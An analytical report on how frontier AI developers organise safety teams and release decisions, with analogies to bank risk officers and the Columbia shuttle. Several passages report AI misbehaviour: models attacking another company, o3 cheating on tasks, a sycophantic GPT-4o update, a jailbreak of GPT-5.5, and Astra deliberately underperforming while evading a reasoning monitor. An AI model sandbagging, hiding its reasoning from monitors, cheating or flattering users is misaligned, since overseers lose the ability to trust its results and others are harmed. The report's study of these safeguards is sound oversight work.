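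Later events don't settle the argument. OpenAI's staff missed the early signs of the Hugging Face incident in May and June, when Heidecke still ran safety systems, and the break-in began the day after Zeff's article appeared, so the merger can hardly have caused it. TNW reported that in early August OpenAI slowed its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Safety concerns could evidently still delay a model under the new arrangement. But OpenAI hasn't said who made that decision, and the case for caution was unusually easy to make a few weeks after its models had attacked another company. The delay therefore doesn't show whether a safety team would have leverage when it needs it most, which is when the evidence is ambiguous and nothing has gone wrong recently.

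During a reorganisation, staff may not know whom to tell about a problem, whichever structure the company ends up with. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of OpenAI's safety teams, among those who left in July. It also cites a Wired report that the groups responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as the escapes came to light.

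### Reporting lines at other developers

One way to compare companies is by how far up the organisation chart the reporting lines for safety and model-building meet, because the person at that point settles disputes between them. Outsiders can only partly determine this. Much of the public information about the other developers dates from 2024 and 2025, and their arrangements may have changed since.

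| Developer | Lowest known executive over both safety and model-building | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Vice president of research and safety (July 2026) | How many of the safety staff are in this line |
| Anthropic | Chief science officer, for alignment research (2024) | Whether the other evaluation groups share this line |
| Google DeepMind | Not public | Whom the head of safety and alignment answers to |
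| Microsoft | Chief executive, for the central responsible AI office (2025) | The line for people who test Microsoft's own models |
| Meta | Not public | Whom the preparedness and red-teaming lead answers to |

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to OpenAI's than its reputation might suggest. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company applies its safety framework. TechCrunch had reported that May that Jan Leike, the former co-leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, would report to Kaplan after moving to Anthropic. So a senior scientist with an interest in better models also oversaw the rules for containing them. Some testers worked outside Kaplan's reporting line. Fortune reported in 2025 that the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, sat in the policy department. The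 Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a further check at board level.

Google DeepMind has described its councils in more detail than its managers. In April 2025 it said that Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, led a council on the safety of very capable AI, which worked alongside a broader responsibility and safety council. A council can review a team's work without any say over the team's pay or budget, so outsiders can't tell from the existence of a council whom the evaluators depend on.

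Microsoft has the clearest separation, at least on paper. Its Office of Responsible AI writes rules for the whole company and sits within legal and corporate affairs, under the company's president, Brad Smith, while staff in the engineering groups apply the rules. In this hub-and-spoke arrangement, the two reporting lines meet only at the chief executive. That isn't necessarily an advantage, because in a company of more than 200,000 people a disagreement about one evaluation will seldom reach the chief executive, and someone in the product group may settle it instead.

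Since 2025, Alexandr Wang has led the organisation that develops Meta's AI models. If the company's combined team for preparedness, red teaming and alignment is in that organisation, the first manager it shares with the model developers is Wang or someone below him.

None of the five companies appears to disclose who sets its safety leaders' pay or who can dismiss them. These are two of the most important facts about the leaders' independence, and a company could publish them without revealing anything useful to a competitor or an attacker.

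### Evidence from banks

Banks have argued about the same question for longer, and researchers have measured some of the results. Many banks have a chief risk officer, who oversees the risks that lenders and traders take. In a review of the research, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul (2015) notes that failures in banks' governance and risk management were among the main causes people identified for the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

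Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, hand-collected data on how the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies (companies that own banks) organised risk management. They combined the data into an index of how strong and independent each company's risk function was. The index includes whether the company had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, a rough sign of the officer's standing. Companies that scored high in 2006, before the crisis, had lower downside risk in 2007 and 2008.

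Ellul and Yerramilli also followed the companies from 2000 to 2008 and found lower overall risk where the index was higher. They accounted for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives. They also used fixed effects, a method that in essence compares each company with itself over time, so the result couldn't simply reflect some banks having always been cautious. In a 2012 version of the study, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013, they extended the period to 1995–2010 and found that a higher index went with a lower risk of extreme losses later on and with higher returns on assets. The banks with stronger controls therefore don't seem to have given up profit to reduce their risk.

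An index like this can't separate the effect of the reporting line from everything else that makes a risk officer powerful. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the reporting line directly. Using data on up to 372 US banks, they compared chief risk officers who reported to the board with those who reported to the chief executive. They measured bank performance by return on equity and by the return from holding the bank's stock throughout the crisis. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better on these measures, which in a crisis mostly meant losing less.

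Neither study could assign reporting lines at random. A board that is worried about risk may give its risk officer direct access and also tell the bank to stay out of mortgages, in which case the effect of the board's caution is wrongly attributed to the access. Fixed effects account for caution only if it stays constant, so they miss a board that becomes more cautious in the same year the new risk officer arrives. Ellul and Yerramilli's result held up when they tested for another problem, that a bank's past risks might shape its present controls. The study by Aebi and colleagues covers a single crisis, so it can't show whether the same reporting line would have helped in a different one.

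A bank's risk officer also has much stronger evidence to show a sceptical board than an AI developer's head of safety would. A bank makes thousands of loans and learns from the ones that fail, so the officer can show how past warnings turned out. An AI developer releases a few major models a year and has no comparable record of catastrophes, so direct access to the board may help its head of safety less.

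The other difference is who bears the loss. When loans go bad, the bank's shareholders lose money first, and the board has a duty to them, so it isn't surprising that reporting to the board was good for shareholders. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be people with no connection to the developer, and a board that cared only about shareholders might be no stricter than the chief executive. The banking result therefore applies best to a developer whose directors also have a duty to the public, which is the stated purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's Trust. Even there, it supports giving a senior risk officer standing and a way to report to the board, but the two studies are little help in deciding where evaluators should work, because neither compared risk staff who sat among the lenders with risk staff who sat apart.

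### The Columbia recommendation

The best-known case for separating technical judgement from schedule and budget comes from the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

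The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its report that August, found faults in NASA's organisation as well as in the foam. The shuttle programme's managers were responsible for cost and schedule but could also waive technical requirements, and safety staff depended on the programme for funding. The board thought that under this arrangement, cost and schedule pressure could influence safety discussions without anyone intending it. It also found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when NASA's usual rule was that someone had to prove it safe. OpenAI's on-call staff faced a similar burden of proof on June 27.

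The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The board also recommended giving the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

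This would have moved only the power to set requirements and grant exceptions out of the programme. Most engineers would have kept working beside the people building and flying the shuttle. Similarly, an AI developer could keep evaluators close to the model team, as Chen wants, while someone outside research decides whether the team may skip a planned test or dismiss a high score as a grading error. The critics' objection would then apply to fewer decisions, but these are the decisions that matter most when a launch is close.

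NASA followed the recommendation in part. In 2003 it set up an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests and analyses. Before the shuttle flew again in July 2005, NASA made its chief engineer the independent technical authority, acting through senior engineers who held formal warrants for particular systems. About a year later a new administrator replaced the warrants with a system that worked through the engineering departments of NASA's field centres. Programme managers still didn't control those departments, but the centres relied on the programmes for much of their work, so the separation was arguably weaker than the board had asked for.

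The shuttle's later record can't show whether any of this helped. The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so even a much longer safe run would not have shown how much the new reporting lines had helped.

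## Turning evaluation results into a release decision

The Columbia investigators proposed a technical authority that could refuse waivers to NASA's managers. Evaluators at AI developers rarely have that power. They report their results to a committee or an executive, and someone responsible for the whole business decides whether to launch. A release gate is a point that a model cannot pass until a named person or body approves. Most frontier developers have one on paper, but it has little effect if its approvers can't refuse, or if the launch goes ahead when their review runs late.

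### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI has published the most detailed description of how it decides whether to release a model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on each new frontier model and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, which judges whether the model has reached one of two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while a "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group also reviews the planned safeguards and can recommend a launch, more testing or stronger protections.

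The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has final say within the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI sets no deadline for the Safety Advisory Group, and leadership can decide without it because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This addresses a reasonable concern that the group could block a launch by never reaching a conclusion. But it also lets leadership proceed when the group needs another week to understand a confusing test result. A deadline with one automatic extension would prevent indefinite delay and still give the group more time.

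The framework dates from April 2025 and still seems to be in force. In May 2026, when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal obligations, it called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it, which is a stronger power than any the framework mentions. OpenAI agreed to this with Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government, reportedly joined the committee in September 2026. His background lets him question an evaluation directly instead of relying on management's account. However, the committee can act only on problems it hears about, and its members have other jobs.

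Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they first had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need approval from either. The Trust influenced releases mainly through the directors it appoints.

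Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision dropped its commitment to pause training if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. The revision also recast many of the stricter safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and gave a larger role to risk reports, in which Anthropic explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That may be true, but the change also makes a failure harder to identify. Outsiders could have caught the company breaking its commitment to pause, but a risk report can be unconvincing without breaking any rule. The Trust's new right to request outside reviews of these reports is therefore more important than it would have been under the old policy.

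Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has the firmest wording. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company can make it generally available only after a governance body has approved the safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate. Because the rule applies only to these models, its effect depends heavily on whether evaluators find that a model has reached a critical level.

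Meta and Microsoft both leave the decision to executives. In Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team that the company doesn't name can approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Microsoft's 2025 framework gives the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Whoever recommends a release has to argue to them in writing that the safeguards have brought the risk down to low or medium and that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

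| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | If the review is late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | Leadership can decide without the group |
| Anthropic | Staff who write the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | The board | No published rule |
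| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A governance body | Not public | A model at a critical level waits |
| Meta | Research, product and review staff | An unnamed leadership team | Not public | No published rule |
| Microsoft | Staff who document the tests and safeguards | Executives over AI governance, or delegates | Not public | No published rule |

The last three rows describe policies from 2025, which the companies may have revised since.

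### Advice, vetoes and written reasons

A company can give its evaluators, or the committee that speaks for them, different amounts of power over a release. They may have a veto, or they may only give advice that the decision-maker is free to ignore. A middle option lets the decision-maker overrule them but requires written reasons on the record. Each of these arrangements works differently when several groups share the testing.

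A central team gives an executive a single recommendation, and if the executive rejects it, both the executive and the team know it. If three separate groups make recommendations and two are favourable, the executive can rely on those two without feeling that they have overruled anybody. Someone therefore has to combine the recommendations before the executive decides. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, gave this job to the Preparedness team, which collected evidence and safeguard proposals from other teams for its reports to the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 version keeps the reports but doesn't assign them to a particular team. OpenAI now has a different research leader for each risk area, so the Safety Advisory Group may have to combine the evidence itself.

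When more groups hold a veto, more safe releases are blocked by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that each group wrongly blocks 5% of safe releases. A single central team would then block 5%, three groups whose mistakes are independent would block 14% (1 − 0.95³), and six would block 26%. An executive who sees a quarter of safe launches wrongly blocked will soon look for a way to take the vetoes back. Giving the only veto to a committee avoids this increase, but the committee then needs to understand hacking and virology well enough to tell a real alarm from a mistaken one.

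A veto can also make its holder timid. An adviser loses little if a doubtful concern turns out to be wrong, but someone who delays a launch for two weeks over a grading error will remember the mistake, and so will their colleagues. Evaluators may therefore report concerns more freely if another body holds the veto.

Requiring written reasons adds little work when the reasons are good. An executive who thinks a cybersecurity score came from a faulty test can say so in a paragraph, and the evaluators can check the claim. A central team's objection needs only one reply, but when several groups object, the executive may answer each objection adequately and never address how the risks combine. The company should therefore require a single reply that covers all the objections together.

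OpenAI has parts of such a system. The Safety Advisory Group explains each recommendation to leadership, and OpenAI keeps a record of the group's reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendations on capability levels, with limits for highly sensitive information. For major launches, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for the decision. But the framework doesn't require the chief executive to answer the group in writing after rejecting its advice, so OpenAI could publish its reasons for releasing a model without explaining why it rejected the group's recommendation.

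### A model that changes in week five

A recommendation is only useful if the evaluators tested the model that the company is about to release. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported complaints that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. OpenAI replied that those versions were basically identical to the final ones. Whether an earlier version is similar enough to the final one depends on what changed, which is easier to see with a schedule.

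Suppose a company releases a model every six weeks and its evaluations take four weeks. The evaluators start on the first day and finish at the end of week four, having found nothing alarming. At the start of week five, two weeks before launch, the model team makes a change. The table shows which results would still hold after each of three possible changes. The durations are invented, and the tests run in parallel, so the slowest one determines the total time.

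| Evaluation | Time needed | Extra training on coding | Looser misuse classifier | New web-browsing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated capability tests | 2 days | Rerun | Still valid | Rerun those that use tools |
| Expert hacking tests | 2 weeks | Rerun | Still valid | Rerun |
| Biology study with novices | 4 weeks | Probably still valid | Still valid | Doubtful |
| Behavioural tests | 1 week | Rerun | Still valid | Rerun |
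| Jailbreak tests | 1 week | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun |

The looser classifier doesn't affect most of the results because evaluators measure capability with the classifier switched off. The browsing tool undermines more of the results, even though it doesn't change the model's weights, because a novice can now get the model to look up information it lacks. Extra coding training is the hardest case. It clearly affects the model's hacking ability but probably not its biology ability. That second judgment is someone's opinion, and the only complete check takes four weeks.

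The first of the company's three remedies is to rerun only the tests that the change affects. After the coding change, the automated, behavioural and jailbreak tests fit easily into the remaining two weeks. The change affects the expert hacking tests most, but they would finish on launch day, leaving no time to read the results, so the company would have to shorten these tests.

A company can leave a safety margin below each threshold, so that a small late improvement doesn't push the model over. Suppose a score of 60% counts as dangerous, and late changes in the past have raised scores by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3. If such changes follow a normal distribution, a model that scored 57% before the change has about a 37% chance of reaching 60% afterwards. At 53%, the chance is just under 5%. A company that wanted to keep the risk below 5% would have to treat any model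 above 53% as if it had reached 60%. It would apply expensive safeguards to some models that didn't need them, and it couldn't rely on the margin for a new kind of change, because the margin is based on past ones.

Late safety training can lower a model's score without lowering the ability behind it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 63% on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning level. Many of the wrong answers were refusals. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). This is an upper bound, so the true figure could be anywhere between 63% and 90%.

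The remaining option is to delay the release. A full retest would finish at the end of week eight, two weeks late. If this happened in every cycle, the company would release about six and a half models a year instead of nearly nine. Delaying also only works if the model team stops making changes, because otherwise the new results will be out of date too. If testing takes four weeks, a company with a six-week cycle must freeze the model by the end of week two to have valid results on launch day, and earlier if it wants time to consider them before deciding. That leaves the model team very little time to make changes, so there will always be pressure to allow exceptions to the freeze.

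For the coding change, it probably makes sense to rerun the affected tests in full, accept a delay of a few days for the hacking results, and rely on a margin for biology. But someone first has to decide which tests the change affects. The model team knows the most about the change but also has the strongest reason to call it minor. A central team can decide once for the whole company, if the model team tells it what changed. If each risk area has its own leader, each can judge their own area, but all of them need to hear about the change, even those the model team thinks it doesn't affect.

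OpenAI's framework covers updates to existing models if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases. This is somewhat circular, because a company often learns that an increase was unexpectedly large by running the tests. The automated tests in the example take two days, so a company could run them after every change and use the results to decide what else to repeat.

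### When testing and the decision came apart

The 2024 launch of GPT-4o is the best-known case of a developer setting a release date before it had the safety results. According to a Washington Post report that July, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the safety tests were finished, and the tests for catastrophic risks took place within a single week. A member of the Preparedness team told the paper that this was enough time to complete them but that the schedule had been squeezed. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Nobody has shown that longer testing would have found a danger in GPT-4o, so the case is weak evidence that the tests were inadequate. It is better evidence of pressure on the release decision, because planning a launch party before testing is finished makes it much more awkward for anyone to recommend waiting.

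Outside testers had a similar complaint about o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time, using only simple agent software, and that more elicitation effort would probably have produced higher scores. The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access any outside tester had was more than two weeks, the third of five options, below "more than three weeks". The two accounts are compatible, since the newspaper described some testers and OpenAI was asked about the longest period.

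Even in a short time, METR found that o3 sometimes cheated on its tasks, so short access is mainly a problem when the results are reassuring. The Financial Times quoted a GPT-4 tester as saying that some dangerous capabilities had come to light only two months into testing. OpenAI had the final say over what went into o3's system card, and outside testers needed its approval to publish results from before the release.

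The dispute over GPT-5.5 in April 2026 was a real case of the week-five problem. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of forbidden request, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. In Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Shakeel Hashim wrote that the institute couldn't properly test that version, and argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

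Hashim accepted that the new safeguards might well be robust, and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning suspicious accounts. The process worked in that an outside finding led the company to fix a serious flaw before launch, but the check on the fix was inadequate. The people who had just broken the old version were best placed to break the new one, and they wouldn't have needed long. If each expert still found a jailbreak every six hours on average, at random moments, three of them working for eight hours would have less than a 2% chance of finding nothing. The six-hour estimate rests on a single success, so the real chance could be quite different, but one more day of testing by the institute would still have been much more useful than none.

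In these three cases the evaluators lacked time or access. With the GPT-4o update of April 2025, evaluators noticed the problem, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The new version, which began rolling out on April 25, was sycophantic, flattering users, agreeing with bad ideas and encouraging people's doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In a May 2 account of what had gone wrong, OpenAI disclosed that some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

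The user trial was especially poor evidence here because people tend to like being flattered. The testers had only a vague impression that something was wrong, and vague impressions usually carry less weight than precise figures. Giving the testers a veto might have stopped the update, though they might not have used it over something they could only describe as a feeling. Requiring written reasons could have been enough, because someone would have had to explain why the user data resolved the testers' concern and might have noticed that it didn't.

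OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy to its launch tests, and let some users try new versions early. If kept, these promises would give testers' impressions far more influence. But OpenAI didn't say who would decide whether an impression was serious enough to block a launch.

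The Safety Advisory Group was unlikely to have caught the problem, because it is part of OpenAI's decision chain for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's new framework, published ten days before the update, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into other policies, and flattery is even further from the harms the framework covers.

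### OpenAI slows down Astra

In August 2026, by contrast, OpenAI held back a model because of a test result. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over its hacking ability. OpenAI's posts show that the slowdown had two causes.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
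|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack in July | Paused some work with frontier models, including two weeks of training on its newest ones |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules |
| August 18 | Disclosed the two-week pause, with its largest planned training run still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
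| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released Astra |

OpenAI acted quickly on its evaluation results. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the tests to "the past few days" and the company's conclusion to the night before the announcement. OpenAI's framework requires extra protection for models that the company expects to reach the Critical level as well as for those that have reached it, and the company acted more than three weeks before it confirmed the rating.

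The two-week pause in training is weaker evidence that evaluations can stop a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as a response to the attack, meant to make the company's training systems more secure. OpenAI might well have paused even if Astra's scores had been ordinary. The scores did clearly lead OpenAI to suspend Astra work that fell short of the new rules and to monitor the rest more strictly.

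None of these three posts names the person or body that decided to slow down. They all use "we" and don't mention the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board's committee. The framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or a designee, so it was probably made by Sam Altman or someone he had chosen, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed that. The system card gives a little more detail about the release, attributing the finding that the safeguards were sufficient to a recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group and a determination by OpenAI's leadership. It is still unclear whether a safety body could have forced the slowdown.

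It is also debatable whether OpenAI did what its framework required. For a model with Critical hacking ability, the 2025 text requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote new security rules, paused the Astra work that didn't meet them and allowed the rest to continue. This was enough if the new rules are generously read as the required standard, but on a stricter reading OpenAI should have stopped everything until it had published the standard. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but on August 18 it still described a revision as yet to come.

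A complete halt would have hindered safety work as well, because evaluators need to run a model to test it. On August 18, a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure systems, and it was moving the safety and alignment work first. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

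The evidence for the Critical rating was mixed, and OpenAI interpreted it cautiously. Its own experts had Astra attack a widely used browser without hints. After 29 hours, Astra had broken into a version that turned out to lack some of the browser's usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also took control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Because the Critical threshold concerns well-protected systems, a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have cited Irregular's results.

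Publicity is a poor explanation for the weeks of paused training, which customers couldn't see and which OpenAI said had caused great cost and delay to its research. A sceptic might still say that a frightening label is good publicity. Altman made a similar point about Anthropic in April, when he spoke of "fear-based marketing" in remarks quoted by Transformer.

OpenAI also made lasting changes. An Astra model now has to pass alignment evaluations and then go through a period of restricted use before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. This is an internal release gate, though OpenAI hasn't said who can waive it.

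The tests gave OpenAI good reasons to release Astra in September. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, with the production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private companies that tried to get past Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

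Other results in the same system card give reason to be less comfortable with the decision. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch such a model if it tried this on its own initiative. This matters little for the hacking results, because a model can't fake breaking into a browser, but it matters for the low scores. OpenAI rated Astra below the Critical level in biology and below the High level in AI self-improvement, and both ratings assume that the model was trying. Somewhat reassuringly, OpenAI found no attempt to hide the underperformance when it merely told Astra that a monitor was watching.

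The UK's AI Security Institute also tested how easily Astra could be monitored. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed. The institute had limited time, as it had with GPT-5.5, and couldn't complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, as the models in the Hugging Face attack were.

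## Closing, splitting or merging a safety team

OpenAI released Astra about five weeks after it reportedly broke up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The tests still took place, and the system card covered hacking, biology and AI self-improvement. A team's work can therefore continue after the team is closed, but it can also lapse in an existing team if the people who understood it leave and nobody replaces them.

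### What a team has to hand over

If the work is to survive a reorganisation, six things have to reach the people who take over:

- An owner for each risk. Somebody in particular has to be responsible for noticing that a model has become better at biology.
- The test suites and someone to maintain them. Questions leak into training data, and new models reach full marks. A suite without a maintainer keeps producing scores, but they mean less with each model.
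- The thresholds and the reasons for them. A new team that knows 80% is the warning level, but not why, can't work out the right level when the test changes.
- Computing power. Budgets usually belong to teams, so a team's allocation may disappear when the team does.
- Open findings. Half-investigated oddities tend to exist only in someone's notes or memory. The message board that OpenAI staff saw in late May 2026 was a finding of this kind, and it failed to reach the right people even without a reorganisation.
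- Someone who sees all the risks together and can spot dangerous combinations.

It is easy to lose one of these even when each is fairly safe. Suppose each has a 90% chance (an invented figure) of surviving a reorganisation, independently of the others. The chance that all six survive is then 53% for one reorganisation and 28% for two. In practice the chances are probably linked, since a careful manager will hand over everything and a hurried one may lose several at once.

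When a developer closes, splits or merges a safety team, outsiders can usually find out where the team's members went and sometimes who became responsible for a risk, but they almost never learn what happened to the team's unresolved findings.

### Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems far more capable than people. Co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

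Six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). One of them said OpenAI had never explained how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The team existed for only about ten months, so at 5% a year it would have been due roughly 4%. Receiving far less than 20% therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

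The refused requests are stronger evidence. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for more computing power between quarterly budgets, and Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely turned Superalignment down. The team's computing power came out of the ordinary budget, so the pledge doesn't seem to have set any aside that managers couldn't use for something else. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune, but Leike had already written publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

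Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other directors to fire Sam Altman, who returned within days. One said it had existed from the start. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips.

Sutskever and Leike, the team's leaders, both left in May 2024. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time", according to *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Accounts differ on whether the two left before OpenAI began closing the team. According to Kahn, OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, after Leike resigned that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI disbands team devoted to artificial intelligence risks*, an AFP story published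 by Trends MENA, reports that OpenAI began dissolving the team weeks earlier. If AFP is right, the departures can't have been the reason for closing the team, because OpenAI was already dissolving it.

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work but left for Anthropic that August, about three months later. OpenAI had meanwhile changed the direction of the work. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by calling for "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, which in practice meant more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones. A researcher who moved to another team might therefore have still worked on alignment, but on a different project.

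### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left after six years at the company to do policy research with more independence and fewer limits on publishing. OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The team worked on policies to help both the company and society, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

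This is the best-documented handover of the four, because Brundage described it in a farewell message, which Obsolete's *End of an Era* reproduces. The economic researchers, until recently a sub-team, moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The other staff went to various teams, and Brundage was working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Achiam's new Mission Alignment team.

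The message doesn't name anyone to take over Brundage's own role of telling executives and the board where OpenAI fell short. In a separate post, Brundage wrote that he had already told them "a fair amount" about the gaps. Those gaps were still open, and there is no public sign of who followed up on them.

A group's work can change even when the group stays together under a clear owner. In December 2025 Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, had left after warning colleagues of a tension between rigorous research and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI defended the research as rigorous.

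Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded it, moved its seven employees to other teams and made its leader, Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam had left the company by August. A project that started under Brundage could have been through three teams in less than a year and a half, and then lost the manager who took it over in 2024.

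Neither team was responsible for testing models before release, so closing them left no visible gap in the system cards. Any loss is hard to measure because people outside the company can't see whether executives missed advice they would otherwise have received.

### Preparedness before the dispute

Preparedness was the team closest to release decisions. OpenAI set it up in late 2023, and its leadership changed repeatedly.

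| Period | Head | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| July 2024 to March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | He moved to healthcare applications |
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Nobody named publicly | Altman advertised the job in December 2025 |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | He moved to work on self-improving AI |

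OpenAI didn't announce either of the first two changes. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that Tejal Patwardhan managed the daily work under Quiñonero Candela. This may have kept the work steadier than the list of heads suggests. A former senior employee found Mądry's removal especially alarming and said he had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

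In early 2025, OpenAI changed how its preparedness work was organized as well as who managed it. A spokesperson said that the company had brought all governance under the Safety Advisory Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and had distributed the preparedness work across several teams, including ones working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. In principle, the Safety Advisory Group could now provide the overall view while the teams did the testing.

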